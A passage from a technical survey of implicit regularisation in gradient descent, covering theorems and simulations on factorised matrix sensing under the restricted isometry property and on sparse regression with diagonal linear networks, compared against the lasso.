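Li, Luo and Lyu give the exact solution for infinitesimal steps. With time measured in units of 1/η steps, u² stays near zero until about time ln(1/α)/μ, then rises quickly to μ. For α = 10⁻⁶ and eigenvalues μ of 1 and 0.5, the rises happen at about times 14 and 27. At time 20 the two eigenvalues of UUᵀ are 1 and 0.0005, so the model is nearly rank 1. Training therefore starts with low-rank matrices and adds each direction only after fitting the stronger ones.

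Real training has fewer than d² measurements, so 𝒜ᵀ𝒜 cannot be close to the identity on all matrices. U also depends on the measurements after the first step, which rules out a simple appeal to averages. The RIP deals with both difficulties, provided UUᵀ − M* is nearly low rank. If Q has rank at most q and δ is the constant of order q + 1, then

‖𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) − Q‖ ≤ δ‖Q‖_F,

where the norm on the left is the spectral norm. To prove this, note that the spectral norm of a matrix B is the largest value of xᵀBy over unit vectors x and y. For B = 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) − Q this value is

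⟨𝒜(Q), 𝒜(xyᵀ)⟩ − ⟨Q, xyᵀ⟩.

The matrix xyᵀ has rank 1 and Frobenius norm 1, so the inner-product lemma bounds the difference by δ‖Q‖_F.

The choice of the spectral norm matters because the spectral norm of the deviation 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) − Q limits how fast any single direction of U can grow, which is why training the factor succeeds. Suppose d = 100 and n = 2,000, with Gaussian measurements and a fixed symmetric Q. The deviation then has a Frobenius norm of about 1.6‖Q‖_F, which is larger than that of Q itself, but its spectral norm is only about 0.32‖Q‖_F because it is spread over 100 directions.

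### Why a small start protects the factor

The directions in the column space of M* are signal directions, and the rest are error directions. Early in training UUᵀ is negligible, so D is close to −𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*). A signal direction of strength μ = 1 grows by a factor of about 1 + η per step. The lemma implies that an error direction grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηε per step, where ε is at most δ‖M*‖_F.

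From size α, the signal reaches order 1 after about ln(1/α)/η steps. In that time the error direction grows to about

α · exp(ε ln(1/α)) = α^(1−ε).

With α = 10⁻⁶, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the signal grows a million-fold in about 1,400 steps. Over the same steps, the error direction grows only four-fold, to 4 × 10⁻⁶, and contributes the square of that, 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, to UUᵀ. The error direction stays small even when ε is much larger. For a rank-2 matrix with both eigenvalues equal to 1, the Gaussian example above gives an ε of about 0.45, and the error direction reaches only about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The error direction then grows more slowly, because D shrinks along with UUᵀ − M* as the model fits the signal.

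Weak signal directions make the problem harder. If the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M* is 1/κ, its direction needs κ ln(1/α)/η steps. If the error grew at a constant rate, it would reach α^(1−κε) by then. With α = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, this is 10⁻³ for κ = 5 but of order 1 for κ = 10. Since ‖M*‖_F is at most √r when the largest eigenvalue is 1, this rough estimate suggests keeping δ well below 1/(κ√r).

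The earlier example, in which the measurements record everything except the trace, can be solved exactly. With d = 100, 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) = Q − (trace(Q)/100)I. If M* has rank 2 and both its nonzero eigenvalues are 1, then D starts close to −M* + 0.02I, so the two signal directions grow at rate 0.98 and the 98 error directions shrink at rate 0.02. The identity term, initially 0.02I, vanishes as the trace of UUᵀ approaches 2. Training ends close to M*, although M* + cI fits the data equally well for every c > 0.

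### Why training the matrix directly fails

Gradient descent on M itself uses the same matrix D but adds it instead of multiplying by it:

M ← M − η𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M − M*).

The population version of gradient descent on M itself moves in a straight line from zero to M*, so it also passes only through low-rank matrices. This does not guarantee recovery on real data, because the first step from zero adds η𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*), which contains the deviation 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*) − M* as well as the signal M*. The size of this addition does not depend on how small M is. By the time the signal is of order 1, each error direction may have received an error of order ε. With ε = 0.1 and 100 such directions, the squared error can be about 100 × 0.01 = 1, as large as a unit signal.

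This agrees with the earlier result that direct training from zero ends at the minimum-norm fit. With 2,000 Gaussian measurements of a symmetric 100 × 100 matrix, which has 5,050 independent entries, that fit fails to recover 60% of the squared norm on average. Training the factor U avoids this because the deviation multiplies U, so a direction that starts at 10⁻⁶ can change only in proportion to its size.

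### The theorem of Li, Ma and Zhang

The argument so far is circular. The lemma needs UUᵀ − M* to be nearly low rank, and UUᵀ − M* stays nearly low rank only if the lemma keeps the error directions small. Li, Ma and Zhang resolve this by induction over the steps. They split U into a signal part Z of rank at most r and an error part E, so that

UUᵀ − M* = (ZZᵀ + ZEᵀ + EZᵀ − M*) + EEᵀ.

The bracket has rank at most 3r, so the RIP of order 4r applies to it. EEᵀ may have high rank, but splitting it into rank-one pieces bounds the deviation by δ times its nuclear norm. That norm is at most d‖E‖², or 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for d = 100 and ‖E‖ = 4 × 10⁻⁶. So if E is small at one step, the next step stays close to the population step and E remains small. The signal must also converge before these deviations add up.

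For the theorem, scale M* so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and let κ be the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. Start from α times any orthogonal d × d matrix. Suppose the measurements have the RIP of order 4r with

δ ≤ c/(κ³√r log²d)

for a small constant c. Suppose also that η ≤ cδ and that α is at most c times the smaller of δκ√r and 1/d. Then, up to a constant factor,

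‖UUᵀ − M*‖_F² ≤ α√d/κ²

at every step between about κ log(d/α)/η and about 1/(η√(dκα)).

This error bound depends on the size of the initialisation, α, and not on the d² parameters as such. Shrinking α also widens the window of steps in which the bound holds. For d = 100 and κ = 1, ignoring constants, the window runs from 18/η to 100/η steps when α = 10⁻⁶, and from 28/η to 10,000/η steps when α = 10⁻¹⁰. Early stopping is therefore unnecessary in practice if α is small enough, though the theorem does not cover unlimited training. Gaussian measurements need n of order dr/δ², so the required sample size is of order κ⁶dr² log⁴d.

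For rank 1 there is a short proof, which takes the direction of M* itself as the signal. It gives a weaker result, a Frobenius error of order δ log(1/δ) however small α is. The deviation tilts the signal slightly at each step, and the tilted part counts as error. If a is the current size of the signal, the bound on the error part is

‖Eₜ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 + 2ηδ)‖Eₜ‖ + 2ηδa.

The first term alone would keep the error at α^(1−O(δ)), where O(δ) is a constant times δ. The second term leaks signal into the error, increasing the error's size to order δ.

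The full proof removes the leak by letting the signal subspace move. S₀ is the column space of M*, and Sₜ₊₁ consists of all vectors (I − ηD)v with v in Sₜ. The signal Z is the part of U inside Sₜ, and each step carries it into Sₜ₊₁ by construction. Only the old error part can then produce new error. If P is the projection onto Sₜ₊₁,

Eₜ₊₁ = (I − P)(I − ηD)Eₜ.

Li, Ma and Zhang prove that the angle between Sₜ and the column space of M* grows at most linearly in the number of steps, which keeps ‖E‖ below 4α while the signal grows. The smallest singular value of the signal increases by a factor of at least 1 + η/(8κ) per step until it reaches half its target. After that, the squared error falls by a factor of 1 − η/(8κ) per step, down to a floor set by E.

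Training stays simple both when the measurement matrices commute and when they satisfy the RIP, but for different reasons. If they commute, M stays on a surface that depends on the measurement matrices but not the labels. Under the RIP, M stays near the set of matrices of rank at most that of M*. This set depends on the labels but not the measurement matrices.

### What the simulations found

Li, Ma and Zhang tested the effect of α on a rank-5 matrix with n = 5dr Gaussian measurements. Smaller values of α narrowed the gap between training and test error. When U started at the identity (α = 1), the relative training error fell below 10⁻⁴ while the relative test error stayed around 0.1. With α = 0.01, the test error was still falling after 100,000 steps, which is consistent with the long window in the theorem.

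They also compared the factorised method with gradient descent on M, projected onto the positive semidefinite matrices after each step. The true matrix had rank 1, and n ranged from 5d to 35d. The factorised method recovered it accurately throughout. The projected method needed more measurements and did worse at d = 150 than at d = 100, so the factorised method's advantage does not come merely from keeping M positive semidefinite.

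### Three phases from a random start

In *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2022) replaced the orthogonal start with α times a random Gaussian matrix and allowed any search rank R ≥ r. They wrote M* = XXᵀ, where X has r columns, and divided training into three phases.

**Spectral alignment.** While U is tiny, the term containing UUᵀ in the update is of order α³ and hardly matters. After t steps, therefore,

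U ≈ (I + η𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*))ᵗ U₀.

This is the power method, a standard algorithm that finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by multiplying by it repeatedly. The matrix 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*) can be computed from the data, since it equals Σ yᵢAᵢ/n. Under the RIP it is close to M*, so its r leading eigenvalues are well above the rest. In the rank-2 Gaussian example, the leading two are about 1.05 and all others are below about 0.45. The eigenvectors for the leading eigenvalues soon dominate U. Earlier methods computed these eigenvectors explicitly and started training from them, which is called spectral initialisation. A small random start has the same effect without a separate computation.

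**Saddle avoidance.** After alignment, U points in roughly the right directions but is still small. It lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. U = 0 is a saddle point, and other matrices of rank below r can be too. The r-th largest singular value of U then grows geometrically until it is about a third of the smallest singular value of X. The error part grows much more slowly because its rate depends only on the remaining misalignment and the deviation in the lemma.

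**Local refinement.** UUᵀ then converges to M* at a geometric rate, until the error reaches a floor set by α.

A common way to escape saddle points is to give the parameters a random push. In *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025) tried this on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3. It worked with R = 3, but with R = 4 training converged to a matrix of higher rank with a large error. A large push moves U along the error directions as well as away from the saddle. They proved that an arbitrarily small push still works, because the number of extra steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the size of the push. In their experiments, γ = 10⁻¹⁵ was enough, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

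Stöger and Soltanolkotabi bound the length of each phase. The table gives these bounds for d = 200, r = 5 and α = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, with all non-zero eigenvalues of M* equal to 1. The bounds are in units of 1/η steps and omit a common constant.

| Phase | R = 10 | R = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral alignment | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Saddle avoidance | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Local refinement | 14.8 | 14.8 |

Extra columns shorten only the first phase, because a random start with more columns is more likely to overlap well with the leading eigenvectors. The paper's experiments on matrices of this size, with 10,000 measurements, showed the same pattern. Increasing R from 5 to 10 reduced the number of steps needed for a given accuracy, and further increases up to 30 made little difference.

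Another experiment used R = 180 and varied the initialisation scale α. With α = 10⁻³, training and test error both fell. With α = 0.5, the training error fell to machine precision but the test error barely changed. At this larger scale, the parameters stay close to their initial values, as they do in the networks that linear regression describes.

### The condition for any search rank

Their theorem requires the RIP of order 2r + 1 with

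δ ≤ cκ⁻⁴r^(−1/2),

which Gaussian measurements satisfy once n is of order dr²κ⁸. The order does not depend on R, whereas the earlier bound for all models of rank R needs order R + r. Gradient descent needs less because it stays close to rank r. Pairing a difference of two rank-r matrices with a rank-one matrix in the lemma accounts for the order 2r + 1.

The κ in this condition is the condition number of the factor X, whereas Li, Ma and Zhang use the condition number of M*. The non-zero eigenvalues of M* are the squares of the singular values of X, so the condition number of M* is the square of that of X. For example, if the non-zero eigenvalues of M* are 9 and 1, its condition number is 9 and that of X is 3. The table uses the condition number of M* for both papers.

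| | Li, Ma and Zhang | Stöger and Soltanolkotabi |
|---|---|---|
| Search rank | R = d | any R ≥ r |
| Order of the RIP | 4r | 2r + 1 |
| Largest δ, up to a constant | 1/(κ³√r log²d) | 1/(κ²√r) |
| Order of n for Gaussian measurements | κ⁶dr² log⁴d | κ⁴dr² |
| Squared error as α shrinks | proportional to α | proportional to α^(21/8) |

Reducing α ten-fold therefore lowers the bound on the squared error by a factor of 10 in the first theorem and about 420 in the second. The second theorem also allows α to be arbitrarily small for a fixed δ. In the full version of the first theorem, log²d becomes log²(d/α), so the number of measurements required grows as α shrinks.

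However, the second theorem may require an extremely small α. For R = d, its bound on α contains the factor (2κ)^(−6κ), where κ is again that of M*. This factor is 1/64 for κ = 1 but about 10⁻⁶⁸ for κ = 9. The number of steps grows only with ln(1/α), so reducing α from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶⁸ multiplies it by about 11. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi prove that a far larger α, of order 1/(κd) times the smallest singular value of X, is enough when R = d and the initialisation is orthogonal.

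When R = r, their proof was the first to show, assuming only the RIP, that plain gradient descent with a random start recovers M* in polynomial time. Earlier results had shown that every local minimum is the true solution in this case, but had not ruled out that training spends exponentially long near saddle points.

The sample size is still pessimistic. For r = 2 and κ = 9, κ⁴r² is about 26,000, so even ignoring the unknown constant, n falls below d² only when d exceeds about 26,000. Nuclear-norm minimisation needs only order dr measurements, with no dependence on κ. The extra factor of r arises because the lemma uses the Frobenius norm of Q, which can be √r times its spectral norm, so δ must be smaller. Numerical evidence suggests that gradient descent does not need this factor. Li, Ma and Zhang conjectured that a constant δ is enough, and Stöger and Soltanolkotabi called the best dependence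 on r a major open problem. Later work has made progress on it.

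## Gradient descent in sparse regression (2019 to 2025)

Training a factor of the unknown also works for sparse vectors, where the analysis can follow one coordinate at a time. Two groups proved this independently in 2019. Unlike the matrix theorems, their results allow noisy labels. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019), in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, write the unknown vector as

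w = u⊙u − v⊙v,

where u and v each have d entries and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the second square allows negative coefficients. Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, use the entry-by-entry (Hadamard) product w = g⊙l instead. The two forms differ only by a change of variables, because setting u = (g + l)/2 and v = (g − l)/2 gives u⊙u − v⊙v = g⊙l.

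The product g⊙l describes a small neural network in which each input feature passes through its own hidden unit, with one weight in and one weight out. This makes the weight matrices diagonal, and the network has no nonlinearities, so theorists call it a diagonal linear network. It can represent exactly the same predictors as ordinary linear regression, so any difference in what it learns comes from training.

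### Multiplicative updates

Take the training loss (1/n)‖Xw − y‖². Its gradient with respect to w is 2q, where q = Xᵀ(Xw − y)/n. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to uᵢ is 4uᵢqᵢ and the gradient with respect to vᵢ is −4vᵢqᵢ, so one step of gradient descent is

u ← u⊙(1 − 4ηq), v ← v⊙(1 + 4ηq).

As with the factor U in matrix sensing, each entry of u and v changes only in proportion to its current size.

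Training starts with every entry of u and v equal to a small number α, so w starts at zero. If the steps are small enough, 4ηqᵢ stays between −1 and 1. Each step then multiplies uᵢvᵢ by 1 − (4ηqᵢ)², which is at most 1, so uᵢvᵢ never exceeds α². Therefore, at most one of uᵢ and vᵢ can grow beyond α. A positive coefficient makes uᵢ grow, and a negative one makes vᵢ grow.

The simplest case has noiseless labels and XᵀX/n equal to the identity, so that q = w − w*. For a coefficient w*ᵢ ≥ 0 the entry vᵢ hardly matters, and the update becomes

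wᵢ ← wᵢ(1 + 4η(w*ᵢ − wᵢ))².

Suppose two coefficients are 1 and 0.25, with α = 10⁻³ and η = 0.01. Both squares uᵢ² start at 10⁻⁶. The first grows by about 8% per step and passes half its target after about 175 steps, while the second grows by about 2% per step and takes about 625. At step 400 the first coordinate has converged, but the second is only 0.003. A coordinate with w*ᵢ = 0 never grows, because its multiplier is at most 1.

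### What the restricted isometry property controls

XᵀX/n can equal the identity only if n is at least d. With fewer measurements, the coordinates interfere with one another. Let h = w − w*, and suppose for now that the coordinates off the support are negligible, so that h is k-sparse. Then q = h + p, where p = (XᵀX/n − I)h is the interference. Let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The j-th entry of p is

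⟨Xeⱼ, Xh⟩/n − ⟨eⱼ, h⟩.

Since eⱼ + h and eⱼ − h have at most k + 1 non-zero entries, the inner-product lemma bounds this by δ‖h‖, where δ is the RIP constant of order k + 1. The length ‖h‖ is at most √k times the largest entry of h, so

|pⱼ| ≤ δ√k · maxᵢ|hᵢ|.

If the interference in the example is 10% of the largest remaining error, an off-support coordinate grows about four-fold in the first 175 steps. For the next 450 steps the largest remaining error is 0.25, so the interference is a quarter as strong and the coordinate grows only about 2.5-fold. It ends near 10⁻⁵, but would have reached 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ if the interference had stayed at its initial strength for all 625 steps.

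This decline in the interference matters much more when the target's coefficients vary more widely in size. Scale w* so that its largest coefficient is 1. Halving the largest remaining error from 2⁻ⁱ takes 2ⁱ ln(1/α)/η steps, up to a constant factor, and during those steps the interference is at most δ√k · 2⁻ⁱ. The powers of 2 cancel, so each halving multiplies the off-support coordinates by at most α^(−Cδ√k) for some constant C. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero coefficient in absolute value. There are about log₂κ halvings, so the off-support coordinates stay small if δ√k log κ is below a small constant. The estimates of small coefficients may shrink at first, while the interference exceeds those coefficients, but they start growing once training has fitted the large ones.

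### The theorem of Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini

Let w_max and w_min be the largest and smallest non-zero coefficients in absolute value, ε the desired accuracy, and ν the largest entry in absolute value of Xᵀξ/n, where ξ is the label noise. Vaškevičius and colleagues assume that the design has the RIP of order k + 1 with

δ ≤ c/(√k · max(1, log κ)).

They also require a step size η ≤ 1/(20w_max) and an initialisation scale α no larger than either √w_min/2 or min(ε², ε, 1)/max((2d + 1)², w_max²). For d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and coefficients equal to 1, this means α below 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The number of steps needed is of order κ log(1/α)/(ηw_max), so it grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. After that many steps, every coordinate off the support is at most √α in size, and every coordinate on it is within max(ν, ε) of the truth, up to constants.

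For noiseless data, ν is zero and the squared error is at most of order kε². Since ε can be made arbitrarily small, recovery is exact in the limit as the initialisation size tends to zero.

For independent sub-Gaussian noise with variance σ², ν is of order σ√(log d/n). No method can reliably find coefficients much smaller than this, so the theorem treats them as zeros and replaces w_min in κ by the largest of w_min, ε and ν. With ε of the same order as ν and a suitable stopping time,

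‖w − w*‖² ≤ Cσ²k log d / n

with probability at least 1 − 1/(8d³). Like the lasso's, this rate is minimax when k is small enough.

When every true coefficient is well above ν, the bound improves to

‖w − w*‖² ≤ Cσ²k log k / n,

which does not depend on d. The error on a true coordinate now comes only from noise on the support, and the largest of k noise terms is smaller than the largest of d. This does not contradict the minimax bound, whose worst case includes coefficients close to the noise level. For σ = 1, k = 25, d = 10,000 and n = 500, the two formulas give 0.46 and 0.16 before constants.

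The logarithm in the condition on δ makes the noisy case possible. Li, Ma and Zhang's matrix theorem requires δ below 1/(κ³√r log²d). The same condition with k in place of r would require δ of order n^(−3/2) when the smallest coefficient is near the noise level, because κ is then of order √n up to logarithms. Random designs cannot achieve this, because the squared length of even a single column fluctuates by about n^(−1/2).

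### When to stop

Noise gives every off-support coordinate a small push, of size up to ν, which does not fade as training fits the signal. With n = 500, d = 10,000, σ = 1, true coefficients of 1 and α = 10⁻¹², ν is about 0.2. If we ignore interference and measure time in units of 1/(8η) steps, the true coordinates reach their targets at about time 55. The worst off-support coordinate grows a fifth as fast and passes √α = 10⁻⁶ at about time 207. Stopping between these times gives an accurate, nearly sparse model. By time 276 that coordinate would be of order 1, and longer training eventually fits the noise.

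The number of steps t therefore controls the regularisation. The quantity ηt/log(1/α) plays the same role as 1/λ in the lasso, and validation data can be used to choose it. The theorem's step size depends on the unknown w_max, but one trial step of gradient descent from u = v = 1 gives an estimate. There w = 0, so a tiny step η multiplies uᵢ by about 1 + 4ηw*ᵢ. Subtracting 1 from the largest multiplier over all entries of u and v, then dividing by 3η, gives a value between w_max and 2w_max if δ is at most 1/(20√k) and the signal is strong enough.

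A single step size small enough for the largest coefficient makes the smallest one slow to learn. Vaškevičius and colleagues therefore proposed a second algorithm, which repeatedly doubles the step size of coordinates that are still small. The number of steps then depends on log κ instead of κ, and the total computation is of order nd up to logarithmic factors, about as much as it takes to read the data. On a target with coefficients 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, the plots cover 40,000 steps for the first algorithm and 2,500 for the second.

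### Simulations against the lasso

Vaškevičius and colleagues compared their second algorithm with the lasso and with oracle least squares, which fits only the features in the true support. The default setting had n = 500, d = 10,000, k = 25, σ = 1 and design entries of ±1. For gradient descent, they chose the stopping time on a validation set of n/4 examples. For the lasso, they tried 200 values of λ and kept the estimate closest to the true w*, which gave the lasso an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, where w* is unknown.

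Once the coefficients were large enough, gradient descent nevertheless came close to oracle least squares, and the lasso did not. The theory predicts this change when w_min is above 2ν. Noise can slow a true coordinate by ν and speed up a false one by ν, so above this threshold every true coordinate grows faster than every false one. The threshold is at most about 0.4 in the default setting. Reducing the noise or increasing n produced the same change. In the strong-signal setting, the lasso's error also increased with d, while gradient descent's stayed level with the oracle's.

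The gap between the lasso and gradient descent comes from the lasso's penalty. If XᵀX/n is the identity, the lasso shrinks every least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ in magnitude to zero. Removing the noise from the d − k irrelevant features requires λ of order σ√(log d/n), so the lasso also shrinks every large coefficient by that amount. Gradient descent does not shrink coordinates that have already converged.

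### The concurrent theorem of Zhao, Yang and He

Zhao, Yang and He adapted Li, Ma and Zhang's induction to vectors. They divide the non-zero coefficients into k₁ strong ones, of size at least 2σ log d √(log d/n), and k₂ weak ones, of size at most 2σ√(log d/n), and assume that none lie in between. With α at most of order 1/d, early-stopped gradient descent has a squared error of order

max(α², σ²k₁/n, σ²k₂ log d/n).

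If every coefficient is strong, this is σ²k/n, the rate of least squares on the known support. The table compares the two theorems up to constants. In Zhao, Yang and He's theorem, κ is the ratio of the largest coefficient to the smallest strong one, and the largest coefficient must be bounded by a constant.

| | Vaškevičius and colleagues | Zhao, Yang and He |
|---|---|---|
| Largest δ of order k + 1 | 1/(√k log κ) | 1/(κ√k log(d/α)) |
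| Step size | 1/w_max | 1/(κ log(d/α)) |
| Squared error, all coefficients strong | σ²k log k/n | σ²k/n |
| Squared error, all coefficients weak | σ²k log d/n | σ²k log d/n |

The factor κ comes from the proof, which requires the off-support coordinates to stay within a constant factor of their starting size throughout the first phase. In return, the small δ removes the factor log k from the strong-signal rate. But Vaškevičius and colleagues point out that when the smallest strong coefficient approaches the noise level, random designs again cannot meet the condition on δ.

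Zhao, Yang and He compared gradient descent with the lasso, SCAD and MCP in simulations with n = 200, four non-zero coefficients and noise, tuning every method on validation data. SCAD and MCP are penalties designed not to shrink large coefficients. The table gives the median squared error relative to ‖w*‖², in thousandths.

| Design | Gradient descent | SCAD | MCP | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
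| d = 500, independent features | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 3.11 |
| d = 2,000, correlation 0.5^\|i−j\| | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 6.98 |

The small gap between gradient descent and both SCAD and MCP supports the explanation that the lasso does worse mainly because it shrinks its coefficient estimates. Prediction errors on noisy test labels differed far less. In the first design, the root-mean-square error was 0.638 for gradient descent and 0.676 for the lasso, and noise alone accounts for about 0.636.

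### What δ of order 1/√k costs

Both theorems need δ to shrink like 1/√k. Gaussian designs have a given δ once n is of order k log(d/k)/δ², so substituting δ = c/(√k log κ) gives

n of order k² log²κ · log(d/k).

The lasso needs only order k log(d/k) measurements. For k = 25 and d = 10,000, the exact limit formula for Gaussian designs implies that about 27,000 measurements are needed for a restricted isometry constant of δ = 0.2 at order 26, even if c = 1. That is more than the 10,000 unknowns, whereas the simulations succeeded with 500 measurements.

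The extra factor of k comes from bounding the interference for every sparse h at once. If h were fixed before the data were drawn, each off-support entry of p would be close to normal with standard deviation ‖h‖/√n, and the largest of d such entries would be about ‖h‖√(2 log d/n). That is at most √(2k log d/n) times the largest entry of h, which is small once n is well above k log d. The RIP bound δ√k is larger by a factor of order √k because it also covers an h whose errors all line up with one column. The actual h depends on the design through training, so the calculation for fixed h is not a proof. Vaškevičius and colleagues acknowledged that their sample size is suboptimal in k, and reported experiments suggesting that neither the k² nor the RIP itself is necessary.

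Zhao, Yang and He directly tested designs that lack the RIP. They used noiseless data with n = 200, four non-zero coefficients and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. For that design, the rescaled RIP constant of order 5 approaches 0.71 rather than zero as n grows. Gradient descent still recovered w* as α shrank for d up to 10,000, though it converged more slowly than with independent features.

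In *Implicit Sparse Regularization* (2021), Li, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the RIP with a limit on coherence, the largest normalised inner product between two columns. They proved that gradient descent with early stopping reaches the minimax rate if coherence is below c/(kκ). For Gaussian designs, this requires n of order k²κ² log d. The condition is easier to verify than the RIP but does not reduce the number of measurements needed.

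### Deeper networks and smaller starts

That theorem covers networks of any depth D above 2, with w = u^D − v^D and powers taken entry by entry. In one experiment, networks of different depths started from the same value of u^D, and the range of stopping times that gave an accurate estimate grew from 410 steps at depth 2 to 3,096 at depth 3 and 8,062 at depth 4. Greater depth also made recovery possible from larger starting values, but training took many more steps.

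A model with two features and one noiseless measurement, w₁ + ρw₂ = 1 with 0 < ρ < 1, shows why depth matters. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0). Let each entry of u^D and v^D start at a, and let the step size be infinitesimal. The gradient with respect to w₂ is always ρ times the gradient with respect to w₁. At depth 2, these gradients determine the growth rates of log u₁² and log u₂², so while u₁² grows from a to 1, a factor of 1/a, u₂² grows by a factor of (1/a)^ρ and ends at about a^(1−ρ).

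At depth 3 or more, uᵢ grows at a rate proportional to uᵢ^(D−1), so 1/uᵢ^(D−2) falls in proportion to the total push. This quantity must fall from its large starting value almost to zero for the first coordinate to reach order 1, but it falls by only the fraction ρ for the second. So u₂^D ends at about a(1 − ρ)^(−D/(D−2)), a fixed multiple of its starting value. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 10⁻⁶, the second coefficient ends at about 10⁻³ at depth 2 and 8 × 10⁻⁶ at depth 3.

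Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, proved that these rates hold in general. They assume that the ℓ1 problem has a unique solution ŵ with support S, and define

ρ = max over non-zero h with Xh = 0 of (−Σᵢ∈S sign(ŵᵢ)hᵢ) / ‖h_Sᶜ‖₁.

The numerator measures how much a null-space vector can reduce the ℓ1 norm on the support, and the denominator measures how much it adds off the support. Uniqueness makes ρ less than 1. As a shrinks, the distance between the end point of training and ŵ is of order a^(1−ρ) at depth 2 and of order a at any greater depth. Matching lower bounds show that both rates are optimal. Earlier upper bounds did not specify the exponent at depth 2, and nobody had proved lower bounds.

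Their theorem does not assume the RIP, though the RIP limits ρ. If noiseless labels come from a k-sparse vector and δ₂ₖ < 1/3, the earlier proof of the null space property gives ρ ≤ δ₂ₖ/(1 − 2δ₂ₖ), a bound of 1/3 when δ₂ₖ = 0.2. More importantly, the theorem implies that training on noiseless data, with infinitesimal steps and a small enough initialisation, recovers w* whenever w* is the unique solution of ℓ1 minimisation. For Gaussian designs, n of order k log(d/k) is enough for this, so in that setting the k² requirement comes from the proof rather than the training method.

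In experiments with n = 60, d = 300 and k = 5, adding noise pushed ρ close to 1, because the ℓ1 solution that fits noisy labels exactly has a much larger support. At ρ = 0.9, reducing the distance ten-fold requires dividing a by 10¹⁰ at depth 2, but only by 10 at greater depths. For the same ρ, the multiple (1 − ρ)^(−D/(D−2)) is 1,000 at depth 3 and 100 at depth 4. These results are for training to zero error, without early stopping.

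However, deep networks take longer to train and are more sensitive to how they start. The time for a coordinate to leave the neighbourhood of zero grows as 1/u₀^(D−2), where u₀ is its starting size, instead of as log(1/u₀). The limit can also change if the layers start with unequal weights. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that training from an infinitesimally small start then leads to a minimum of a weighted ℓ1 norm, with separate weights for the positive and negative parts of each coefficient. Each norm weight measures how far its coordinate has to travel before it becomes large. In the two-feature model, training selects the wrong feature if its norm weight is less than ρ times that of the right one. The theorem assumes that a perfect fit exists and that no two features tie to grow next, but it requires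 neither the RIP nor any other recovery condition.

Large steps have a similar effect even at depth 2. With infinitesimal steps the product uᵢvᵢ stays constant, and its size determines how heavily the implicit norm penalises the coordinate. Finite steps shrink the product, especially where gradients are large, which is often on the support. The norm then penalises the true features relatively more, and training can end at a denser solution. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, identified a second effect of large steps, a directional bias that can reinforce or cancel the first. Their recovery bound uses a null space inequality instead of the RIP.

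### Training time and the lasso path

The similarity between stopping time and 1/λ has an exact form. Suppose XᵀX/n is the identity and a coordinate has least-squares coefficient b > 0. Train w = g⊙l with infinitesimal steps on the loss ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n), from starting coefficients of size ε. Rescale time as s = 2t/log(1/ε). As ε tends to zero, the coordinate stays at 0 until s = 1/b and then jumps to b. Its average over the time from 0 to s is therefore

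b(s − 1/b)/s = b − 1/s

once s exceeds 1/b, and zero before. This is exactly the lasso solution with λ = 1/s. For b = 1 and s = 2, the current coordinate is 1, while both its time average and the lasso solution with λ = 0.5 are 0.5.

Berthier (2026), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, extended this to arbitrary designs. Let w(λ) be the lasso solution. If every coordinate of w(λ)/λ moves in only one direction as λ falls, the time-averaged path minimises the lasso objective with λ = 1/s in the limit of small initialisation. Otherwise the average is only approximately optimal, with an error that depends on how far the coordinates reverse. In 1,000 random problems with n = 3 and d = 4, the condition held 76% of the time. The theorem assumes neither RIP nor a statistical model of the labels. It also explains that Vaškevičius and colleagues saw such different paths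 from the two methods because they compared the lasso with the current iterate instead of the average.

When the condition holds, the averaged path satisfies the lasso's error bound in this limit. That bound requires only the restricted eigenvalue condition, not the RIP. However, the average also has the lasso's shrinkage. The current iterate avoids it, but the 2019 proofs of the iterate's faster rate for strong signals still require the RIP with δ of order 1/√k.

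## Measurements, noise and running time in matrix sensing (2021 to 2026)

Nuclear-norm minimisation needs only order dr Gaussian measurements, because the δ it requires does not depend on r. The theorems for gradient descent on a factor U require δ ≤ c/√r. Achieving a given δ takes order dr/δ² measurements, so this condition raises the count to order dr²/c². At r = 10, gradient descent therefore appears to need ten times as many measurements, ignoring constants and the condition number.

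### Why the RIP gives r²

The extra factor of r comes from the lemma that bounds the spectral norm of the deviation 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) − Q by δ‖Q‖_F, where Q = UUᵀ − M* is the current error. Q can have rank 2r, so this bound can be as large as δ√(2r) times the spectral norm of Q.

Stöger and Zhu (2024), in *Non-convex matrix sensing*, proved that no sharper bound holds for all low-rank matrices at once. For Gaussian measurements, with high probability, some Q of rank at most r and spectral norm 1 has a deviation of at least √(r²d/n)/16. To find it, fix a unit vector u and consider only matrices with Qu = 0. The deviation in the direction of u is then

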